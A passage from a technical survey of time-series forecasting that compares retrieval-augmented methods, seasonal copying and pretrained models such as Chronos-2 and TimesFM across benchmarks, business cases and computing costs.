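ARIMA's probability forecasts worsened more, with an average loss 16% higher. This is unsurprising because ARIMA treats the match as the recent past of the series and the join as a real event. RAFT's linear predictor avoids this problem because it receives the matches through a separate input and learns during training how to use them.

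### Correcting a finished forecast

*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pretrained model's input unchanged and makes two separate corrections to its output. This works even with a commercial service that returns only forecasts.

One uses matches. A small network weighs the 20 closest ones and combines what followed them into a reference forecast R, aligned with the latest value. If F is the pretrained model's forecast, the corrected forecast is

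F + g × (R − F)

where g lies between 0 and 0.5. The network sets g from measures such as how close the matches are, how well they agree with one another and how far R is from F. Zhang and colleagues trained this network on 50,000 examples from other data and did not retrain it for each new dataset.

The other correction uses the model's past errors. ECHO uses a linear formula to predict the next error from the cycles in the lookback and the forecast, and refits the formula as new outcomes arrive. If a model regularly forecasts evening peaks too low, this correction can raise them even when no good match exists.

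ECHO then averages the two corrected forecasts, giving more weight to the one that has recently been more accurate. Suppose the model forecasts 520 megawatts, the matches give 500 and g is 0.3. The match correction gives 514. If the error correction gives 508 and the match correction has 60% of the weight, the final forecast is 511.6.

Zhang and colleagues applied ECHO to five pretrained models on nine datasets, with a lookback of 512 steps and a horizon of 64. The MSE fell in all 45 cases, by 9.26% on average across the models. The gain varied widely. For Chronos-Bolt on solar power, the MSE fell from 0.469 to 0.359, but for Sundial on electricity it fell only from 0.107 to 0.106.

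The next table separates the two corrections for TimesFM 2.5. The first two columns each average a pair of transformer datasets.

| Forecast | ETTh | ETTm | Exchange | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 alone | 0.306 | 0.214 | 0.059 | 0.135 |
| Corrected with matches | 0.297 | 0.205 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Corrected with past errors | 0.307 | 0.202 | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| Corrected with both | 0.294 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.124 |

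Matches helped on all four datasets, while the error correction helped more on two and made the exchange-rate forecasts much worse. RAF, with the same matches, scored 0.299, 0.213 and 0.058 on the first three datasets, so correcting the output was more accurate on those than extending the input. ECHO added about 6 milliseconds to a forecast that took 26, and it made the electricity forecasts slightly worse at horizons of 336 and 720 steps.

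### Similar pasts with different futures

All these methods assume that similar stretches of a series have similar continuations. Zhou and colleagues tested this by finding the ten training stretches most correlated with each test input, measuring how well their continuations correlated with the real one, and averaging the results by rank. For electricity, the average fell at every step from the closest match to the tenth, giving a rank correlation of 1.000. For exchange rates, the rank correlation was only 0.285, and many continuations bore almost no resemblance to the real one.

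The SARAF method changes how the search selects matches. It adds a bonus to a past stretch's correlation if the stretch has the same hour, weekday or month as the present. It then picks a varied set from the best candidates instead of near-duplicates. When a dataset's mean and spread are less stable, SARAF puts more emphasis on variety and weights the matches more evenly.

SARAF's average MSE was 3.85% lower than RAFT's over eight datasets. Most of this improvement seems to come from using the calendar. The table shows the MSE with one part removed at a time.

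| Version | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Exchange | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.415 | 0.346 | 0.394 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Without the calendar bonus | 0.420 | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.156 | 0.402 |
| Without the preference for variety | 0.415 | 0.347 | 0.400 | 0.151 | 0.396 |
| Without any search | 0.421 | 0.359 | 0.411 | 0.163 | 0.414 |

The calendar bonus accounts for nearly all of the benefit of searching on ETTh1, and for more than a third of it on electricity and traffic. This agrees with the cash machine forecasts described earlier, where restricting matches to the right weekday always helped.

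Variety among the matches made a clear difference only on exchange rates. SARAF measures variety crudely, treating two candidates as duplicates when their similarity scores are close, even if they come from different years. If similarity and variety have equal weight, the two terms cancel and the second match is a random draw from the candidates. The gain on exchange rates is weak evidence that variety helps, because these series are close to random walks and plain DLinear scored 0.386 on them, better than SARAF.

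*Spectral Retrieval-Augmented Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares frequencies instead. Its method, SpecReTF, divides each stretch into short overlapping frames and calculates how much of each frame's variation lies at each frequency, and how the waves line up in time. Later frames count more. In an artificial example, the current series repeats at a frequency of 10 and the record contains two series, with frequencies of 6 and 12. Both have about the same correlation with the current series, but SpecReTF's measure gives the one with frequency 12 a higher score.

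SpecReTF had a lower MSE than RAFT on seven of eight datasets, but by only 2.0% on average. Ignoring the strength of each frequency raised its error on ETTh1 from 0.415 to 0.431, and weighting all frames equally raised it to 0.421. The small gain over RAFT makes sense for seasonal data, because nearly every stretch has the same daily and weekly frequencies. Its frequency-based measure is probably more useful for machines or other systems whose cycles speed up and slow down.

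### Learning which matches are useful

A network can also learn to match stretches of a series by what followed them. Du and colleagues train one to give stretches similar numerical summaries if their continuations were similar. They keep only a representative selection of past stretches and combine the forecast from the retrieved matches with that of an ordinary network. With a lookback of 96 steps, the method improved four networks by an average of 8.4% on seven datasets. The largest gains were on hourly traffic and electricity data, where 96 steps cover less than a week. DLinear's MSE on traffic fell from 0.278 to 0.179. A longer lookback might have supplied some of the same information.

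In *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) ask separately whether the matches improve and whether the forecast improves, two questions that most studies combine. During training, their method ranks past periods by how close their continuations were to the actual continuation of the current period. It then learns to reproduce this ranking from past values alone, because the actual continuation is unknown at forecast time.

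The matches were much better than those found by correlation. Over six datasets and four horizons, the mean squared distance between their continuations and the actual values was 26.7% lower on average, and it was lower in 23 of 24 cases. Part of this improvement may reflect a weak baseline, since correlation ignores the size of the swings, which affects the distance.

The forecasts improved far less. Choi and colleagues moved the forecasts of five trained networks up to 20% of the way towards the average of the ten best matches, using held-back data to choose the amount. The MSE fell in 79 of 120 cases, stayed the same in 15 and rose in 26. On average it fell by 1.41%, with a fall of 3.29% for DLinear and a rise of 0.07% for PatchTST. Forecasts improved in all 20 weather cases and all 20 solar cases. On ETTh1, the matches were better at every horizon, but the forecasts got worse in 14 of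 20 cases.

Better matches don't always improve the forecast. One reason is that errors can cancel out. Suppose two matches miss the actual value by +10 and −10 megawatts. Each has a squared error of 100, but their average is exactly right. A better search might find two matches that both miss by +6. Each then has a squared error of only 36, but their average is also off by 6. Another likely reason is that a good network has already learned much of what the matches contain. A forecaster therefore has to test whether retrieval improves the final forecast.

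### Retrieval or a longer input

Giving a network a longer lookback can forecast worse than retrieving similar periods from old data. In *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting*, Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues (2026) tested PatchTST and other networks on ETTh1 and found that the error rose as the input got longer. RAFT, a retrieval method, reached an MSE of 0.379 with a fixed lookback of 720 steps. Its error was lower than that of the networks with long inputs and the pretrained models Chronos and Moirai, and it took far less computing. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that pretrained models should move towards selective retrieval.

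One dataset is not enough to support such a general conclusion. In the earlier comparison of RAFT with other models, DLinear and PatchTST also did worse on ETTh1 when every network had 720 input steps, but they did much better on electricity and traffic. Those datasets contain 321 and 862 series, while ETTh1 has only seven, so they give a network with a long input far more examples to learn from.

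RAFT is also a poor example of the advantages of a short input, since its 720-step lookback covers 30 days of hourly data. In Han and colleagues' tests, lengthening the lookback from 96 to 720 steps lowered the MSE from 0.387 to 0.367 on ETTh1 and from 0.348 to 0.302 on ETTm1. Both improvements were larger than those from the search itself.

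## Accuracy of plain copying against neural and pretrained forecasters

A plain copy of the last full cycle can beat trained networks whose lookback is much shorter than the cycle. It usually loses to them once their lookback covers the cycle.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this on the seven data sets whose spectral concentration appears earlier. They gave six networks a lookback of only 12 steps, which is half a day of hourly data, three hours of 15-minute data and two hours of the 10-minute weather data. The copy repeated the last week for electricity and traffic, and the last day for the other data sets. They ran each network from three random starts at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

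They also tried four ways of supplying the networks with older information:

- FAN extracts the main frequencies from the lookback and uses what it learned about them in training.
- GTR stores a learned cycle, here 168 steps long, much as CycleNet does.
- RAFT searches the training data for matches.
- SPM, which they built for the study, sorts values into five bins from low to high. It looks up the latest three bins in the record and retrieves the average of what followed them.

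Finally, they gave the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt the same 12 values. The table shows the average percentage change in MSE compared with the six networks alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Data set | Copy | FAN | GTR | SPM | RAFT | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | −44.3 | −16.7 | −17.2 | −5.8 | −21.2 | +35.7 |
| Traffic | −36.7 | −11.2 | +19.5 | −1.0 | −39.9 | +49.8 |
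| Electricity | −32.5 | −7.3 | +20.7 | −2.3 | −31.9 | +38.5 |
| ETTh1 | −8.2 | +1.2 | +8.4 | −0.5 | −16.3 | +22.2 |
| ETTm2 | +3.7 | +17.9 | +54.6 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| ETTh2 | +4.6 | +50.1 | +54.8 | +4.8 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Weather | +24.8 | +1.2 | +13.1 | −2.9 | +8.8 | +6.4 |

Copying was clearly more accurate on the four data sets where most series share a strong cycle. It was less accurate on the two with weak or trend-dominated cycles, though the difference on ETTm2 is within the margin of error. On the weather data, whose series have different periods, choosing a lag for each series cut copying's deficit from 24.8% to 12.6%.

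The horizon made more difference where copying did worse than the networks than where it did better. On the weather data, the copy's MSE was 43% higher than the networks' at 96 steps but 9% higher at 720. On ETTm2, it was 17% higher at the shortest horizon and 6% lower at the longest.

RAFT did about as well as plain copying on electricity and slightly better on traffic. Its gain was twice as large as copying's on ETTh1 but less than half as large on ETTm1. GTR and FAN often made the forecasts much worse.

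### How the advantage depends on the lookback

The comparison gives the copy an advantage because the copy uses values up to a week old that the networks did not have as input. Anyone who can copy the last full cycle has those values and can usually give them to a network too.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used the 12-step lookback only as a stress test, and also retrained the networks with longer lookbacks. The next table shows the copy's MSE relative to that of the retrained networks, in per cent, averaged over horizons of 96 and 336 steps.

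| Data set | Cycle copied | 12 steps | 24 steps | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 24 steps | −9.1 | +18.1 | +29.2 | +32.5 |
| Electricity | 168 steps | −33.6 | −10.0 | +4.5 | +24.8 |
| Traffic | 168 steps | −37.4 | −17.6 | −5.6 | +19.6 |
| ETTm1 | 96 steps | −46.5 | −30.6 | −6.0 | +25.1 |
| Weather | 144 steps | +30.3 | +35.1 | +43.3 | +62.1 |

The copy's error is the same in every column, so only the networks' errors change. On ETTh1, where a day is 24 steps, the networks become more accurate than the copy somewhere between 12 and 24 steps. On ETTm1, where a day is 96 steps, this happens between 48 and 96 steps. With 96 steps, the networks have a lower MSE than the copy on every data set.

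On traffic, however, the copy had a lower absolute error than the networks' average at a horizon of 96 steps. Its MAE was 0.300, while the networks averaged 0.352 even with a 96-step lookback. That lookback covers 96 hours, which is too short to include the same day last week.

A forecaster who can lengthen the lookback should include at least one full cycle, which is 168 steps for hourly data with a weekly pattern. Copying makes more sense when the lookback is fixed, for example in a small device that runs a network its owner can't retrain.

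Past periods can still help as an additional input. With a 96-step lookback, RAFT lowered the networks' MSE by 16% on traffic, 9% on electricity and 3% on ETTh1, but raised it by 12% on ETTm1.

The pretrained model also needed a longer input to come close to the networks on electricity and traffic. At the same two horizons, Chronos-Bolt's MSE on electricity was 41% higher than the networks' when both had 12 input steps, and about equal when both had 96. On traffic, the gap fell from 52% to 6%. But on ETTm1 it grew from 36% to 176%, because the retrained networks gained far more from the longer input than Chronos-Bolt did.

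### Separating the effects of period and horizon

Real data sets differ in many ways at once, so Cakiroglu and colleagues also generated series with smooth, repeating curves and a little noise. They varied the period from 4 to 64 steps, the horizon from 4 to 32 and the lookback from 3 to as many as 192. In each of 1,656 runs, they trained the linear network DLinear either alone or with SPM's lookup.

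For each combination of period and horizon, the gain from the lookup disappeared at a particular lookback. Across the 20 combinations, that lookback had a correlation of +0.71 with the period and −0.23 with the horizon, though the second correlation is not distinguishable from zero.

The boundary was about six periods when the period was 4 steps, and between one and two periods when it was 64 steps. The horizon instead affected the size of the gain. With a period of 64 steps, the largest reduction in MSE grew from 9% at a horizon of 4 to 17% at a horizon of 32.

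In a control experiment, patterns of the same lengths recurred at random times rather than in a fixed cycle. The lookup's largest gains fell from 7–19% to 0.7–2.7%, and the gains disappeared by a lookback of 16 steps, whatever the pattern length. The lookup therefore helps mainly by supplying the parts of a regular cycle that a short lookback leaves out.

The cycle also has to be strong for the lookup to help much. In another simulation, Cakiroglu and colleagues fixed the period at 24 steps and the lookback at 12, and changed only how much of the variation came from the cycle. The lookup lowered the MSE by 0.4% when the spectral concentration was 0.08, about the same as in ETTh2, and by 12% when it was 0.60, about the same as in the electricity dataset.

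### A lower bound on the error

Part of a cycle may not be enough to forecast from. Suppose a series repeats exactly every L steps and a forecaster knows only the last S values, where S is less than L. The lookback then leaves out L − S positions in the cycle.

Let v be the smallest variance that can remain in the value at a missing position after the forecaster has seen S others. Any forecast for a missing position then has an expected squared error of at least v. Every full cycle of the forecast contains L − S such positions, so over a whole number of cycles the average squared error is at least

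v × (L − S)/L = v × (1 − S/L)

For a 96-step cycle, the bound is 0.875v with a lookback of 12 steps, 0.5v with 48, and zero with 96. Copying the full cycle gives no error because this series repeats exactly.

The result depends on v being above zero. This is true if the value at each position is independent of the others, but real cycles are often smooth. If the forecaster knows that the cycle is a single sine wave and knows its period, two well-placed values determine the whole curve, so v is zero and the bound is uninformative.

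The bound also covers only forecasters that have no information about the series beyond the lookback. A trained network has more, because its weights hold information from the training record. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore present the networks' poor results at 12 steps as a measurement that the bound does not explain. The argument applies better to a pretrained model that has never processed the series, although such a model has learned what daily cycles usually look like.

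### Predicting where older data will help

Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to predict from two statistics whether SPM's lookup would help. The first is the p-value of the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which is high when the level of a series wanders. The second is the share of three-bin sequences in the new data that never occurred in the training data, taken from the worst series in each data set. A high share means the lookup often has no exact match.

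The test of the statistics covered 84 cases, one for each combination of seven data sets, six networks and two horizons. For each data set, a rule fitted to the other six predicted the 12 cases. The rule was right in 76% of cases, while always predicting the more common result was right in 69%. The difference is six cases, all from ETTh2, and is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

The rule was right in 15 of 24 cases on exchange rates and influenza counts, which were not used to build it. This is no better than always predicting that the lookup would not help, which would also have been right in 15 cases.

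Spectral concentration was more useful on a very different kind of data, Walmart's daily sales from the M5 forecasting competition. Cakiroglu and colleagues forecast 9,109 series with both a weekly copy and the average of the last five days. When a series where copying did better is paired with one where it did worse, the first has the higher concentration 97% of the time. The two-statistic rule did worse than chance on these data.

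But copying became worthwhile at a concentration of about 0.35 for the sales data and about 0.13 for the energy data. A forecaster can use the measure to rank series within one collection, but should find the cut-off by testing forecasts on that collection.

### Copying the best match in chaotic series

Copying what followed the best past match, instead of the last cycle, has also beaten pretrained models on some data. Zhang and Gilpin compared this method with five general models (Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Time-MoE and Moirai 2.0) and with DynaMix, a model trained on chaotic systems. Each method forecast 300 steps of 135 simulated chaotic systems, from 20 random starting points per system. If the copying reached the end of the known data, it restarted from the match.

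With 512 values of history, copying had the lowest average error of all the methods. It also best reproduced the range of states each system passes through in the long run. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often drifted quickly towards the mean and lost the oscillations. Chronos did better than the other general models, which Zhang and Gilpin explain by the fact that it often copies too. In one example, its forecast closely followed what had come after an earlier, similar stretch of its input.

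Zhang and Gilpin relate this copying to *induction heads*, small circuits that form in transformers during training. If the input contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head predicts B. Several heads together could match a longer stretch and copy what followed it. This might also explain why language models trained only on text can forecast numbers fairly well. Zhang and Gilpin infer the connection from the similarity between the two operations and did not trace such a circuit inside Chronos.

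These results carry over only partly to seasonal data. The simulated systems follow fixed rules and have no measurement noise or trend, so a single close match is a much better guide to the next few steps than in a noisy series. Copying also assumes that the system does not change over time. When the history was short, Chronos beat copying, perhaps because it can continue a local trend.

Heart recordings are the closest to seasonal data in the study, although heartbeats are not perfectly regular. Over 50 steps, copying had an MAE of 0.624, against 0.684 for Moirai, the best of the pretrained models. Moirai had the lower MSE, at 0.851 against 0.916 for copying. On measurements from 28 connected electronic circuits, copying's MAE was 25% lower than that of Chronos, the next best method.

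Zhang and Gilpin suggest extending their method to series that change over time and using it instead of the seasonal naive forecast as a baseline for weather, traffic and finance. That would require the kind of level adjustment described earlier. Several of the models they tested have newer versions, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0.

### Current benchmarks

On broad collections of real series, the best pretrained models are now well ahead of the seasonal naive forecast. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks, fev-bench has 100, and TIME has 98 from 50 data sets chosen to be new to the models. *$t_0$* (2026), a report on a pretrained model of that name, gives recent standings for GIFT-Eval and TIME, and *fev-bench* gives its own. The table shows how far each method's MASE was below the seasonal naive forecast's on these three public benchmarks.

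| Method | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 33.3% | 36.0% | – |
| Chronos-2 | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 29.5% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 27.2% | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | – | – | 23.7% |
| Combination of statistical models | – | – | 16.4% |

On a smaller version of fev-bench, AutoARIMA's MASE was 21.3% below the seasonal naive forecast's, and AutoETS's was 2.3% below. TimesFM 3.0 also leads the full fev-bench when the score covers the whole forecast range. Its loss is 48.7% below the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 47.3% below for Chronos-2.

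Part of Chronos-2's lead on fev-bench comes from outside information, such as planned promotions. On the 42 tasks that include such information, the model's advantage in range forecasts fell from 47.0% to 40.9% without it.

Simple averaging can achieve much of a lead of about 30% over a copy. If a series is a fixed cycle plus independent, bell-shaped noise, as in the earlier derivation, averaging the last four cycles cuts a copy's absolute error by 21%, and perfect knowledge of the cycle would cut it by only 29%.

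Real series also have trends and changing levels, so this is only a rough guide. But the simple baselines in fev-bench are the seasonal naive forecast, the latest value and a straight line, none of which averages several cycles or adjusts an old pattern to the current level. So the benchmark shows that pretrained models beat a plain copy, but it doesn't show by how much they would beat a well-tuned search for matches.

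The lead also varies widely between data sets. *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) gives results for individual GIFT-Eval tasks. The figures below are again reductions in MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Data | Time step | Horizon | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business service monitoring | 10 seconds | Short | 40.3% | 40.7% |
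| Cloud machines, first set | 5 minutes | Medium | 22.3% | 18.5% |
| Cloud machines, second set | 5 minutes | Medium | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Cloud machines, first set | 1 hour | Short | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Cloud machines, second set | 1 hour | Short | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Electricity | 1 hour | Medium | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Electricity | 1 hour | Long | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Electricity | 1 day | Short | 30.8% | 29.6% |
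| Car parts | 1 month | Short | 30.6% | 30.2% |

The two sets of cloud machines share the same time step but give very different results, so the frequency of the data is a poor guide to how much a pretrained model will gain over a copy. On the second set, a copy does almost as well as either model. The models' lead also depends on which cycle the copy repeats. In ChandraMohan's tests on hourly electricity demand, described earlier, choosing the best daily, weekly or blended copy was usually more accurate than using the plain weekly one.

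In the TIME results in *$t_0$*, all the pretrained models beat the seasonal naive forecast by more on strongly seasonal series than on weakly seasonal ones. These models can usually take in many cycles at once. The t0 model, for example, accepts up to 8,192 steps, which is 48 weeks of hourly data.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides series into eight groups by structure and finds none in which copying is the most accurate method. On short GIFT-Eval tasks, TimesFM 3.0's error was 30% to 49% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, depending on the group.

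Single pretrained models no longer hold the top places on GIFT-Eval. In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) ranked their system alongside the 129 complete public entries as of 14 September 2026. Chronos-2 came 44th and TimesFM 2.5 57th. Their system, which came third, tests several pretrained models and retrained versions of them on past data, then picks one model or a blend for each task. The top two systems use software agents or language models to produce or choose forecasts.

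*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a general model for tabular data, with no special training on time series, ranked sixth among 29 methods on fev-bench. The model treats forecasting as a regression on calendar and seasonal features, so it uses much of the same information as a calendar copy.

### Forecasts in business use

Conclusions about copying can reverse depending on whether a company forecasts a total or individual customers. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, found both results at one American marketplace for on-site technical work. The company forecasts monthly sales by taking the figure from the same month last year and adjusting it for recent momentum.

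For the whole market, this adjusted copy came second of 19 methods, and no other method was significantly better. For 1,887 individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The table gives the average RMSSE, a measure like MASE but based on squared errors, for some of these methods over the next six months.

| Method | Rank | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR (neural network trained on all customers) | 1 | 0.806 |
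| TimesFM 2.5 | 3 | 0.831 |
| Weighted average of recent months | 7 | 0.850 |
| Chronos-2 | 8 | 0.852 |
| Median of the last 12 months | 11 | 0.868 |
| Same month last year, with momentum | 23 | 1.090 |
| Same month last year | 24 | 1.100 |

A customer's monthly sales are mostly noise, and a forecast copied from a past month repeats that noise. In a typical month the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's sales move by 32%. A simple average of recent months removes much of the noise and does about as well as Chronos-2, even though it doesn't account for the season. For these customers, averaging gives most of the improvement over copying without a neural network.

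The copy fell from second place to fourteenth of 19 when Islam and Mohammed divided the market into only five groups of more than a thousand customers each.

In the same test on monthly Walmart sales from the M5 competition, the adjusted copy came second of 12 methods for total sales, behind the pretrained model FlowState, and last for individual products in individual stores. A simple form of exponential smoothing was best for those products, slightly ahead of TimesFM. For Australian tourism, where even the regional series are smooth and seasonal, the copy came first of seven methods for the national total and last for the separate series, though only one method beat it significantly on those.

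In *CLOUDADV*, Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) forecast processor and memory use on seven cloud machines in commercial operation, each with 196 days of data, to decide whether the owners could rent smaller ones. The table gives the MAPE for processor use at three planning scales.

| Method | Day (30-minute steps) | Week (6-hour steps) | Month (12-hour steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 16.6% |
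| TimesFM 2.5 | 13.8% | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| TSMixer (neural network) | 18.8% | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 27.9% | 23.5% | 20.9% |
| ARIMA | 29.1% | 19.9% | 22.5% |

The seasonal naive forecast was at a serious disadvantage in this test because Bell and colleagues made it only once, at the start of the test period, and repeated the same day's values for the remaining 39 days or so. The pretrained models and ARIMA made a new forecast at every step, using the latest data. A seasonal naive forecast updated every day would probably have done better, so these figures do not measure how much a pretrained model gains over one.

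A more accurate forecast may not change the decision either. Chronos-2 and TSMixer led to similar recommendations about machine size despite their different errors. The system sizes each machine for the 95th percentile of past use or of forecast use, whichever is higher, so the forecast affects the recommendation only when its percentile is above the historical one. The recommendations would have cut the simulated monthly bill from $1,503 to $708, but Bell and colleagues did not test what a seasonal copy would have recommended.

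### Computing costs

Copying is cheap, but on suitable hardware many pretrained models now take little longer. *fev-bench* gives the median time per 100 series for training and forecasting together:

| Method | Seconds per 100 series | MASE below seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.2 | 30.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.5 | 0% |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.8 | 35.5% |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 1.9 | 30.2% |
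| Toto 1.0 (pretrained) | 22.3 | 28.2% |
| CatBoost | 29.5 | 23.7% |
| Combination of statistical models | 146.9 | 16.4% |
| TFT (neural network trained for each task) | 828.8 | 20.5% |

At these rates, a million series would take 1.4 hours with the seasonal naive forecast, 2.2 hours with Chronos-2 and 17 days with the statistical combination. The pretrained models in this comparison can run on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. They would take longer without such hardware.

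Zhang and Gilpin report a much larger difference, with Chronos needing about a million times as much computation as copying the best match. The fev-bench times cover complete runs of the software, so much of the copy's time is probably fixed overhead. The difference also depends on the pretrained model. Islam and Mohammed found that Chronos T5-Large, an older and larger version of Chronos, took about 50 times as long per series as the other pretrained models they tried and ranked only 20th of 25.

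Somebody also has to train a pretrained model, although its users don't have to. Training the first version of t0, which has 102 million weights, took 28 hours on four high-end graphics processors. The model then needs no retraining when a new series arrives or an old one changes, which is the main reason Bell and colleagues favour pretrained models for cloud machines. A seasonal copy doesn't need retraining either, and it runs on any computer.
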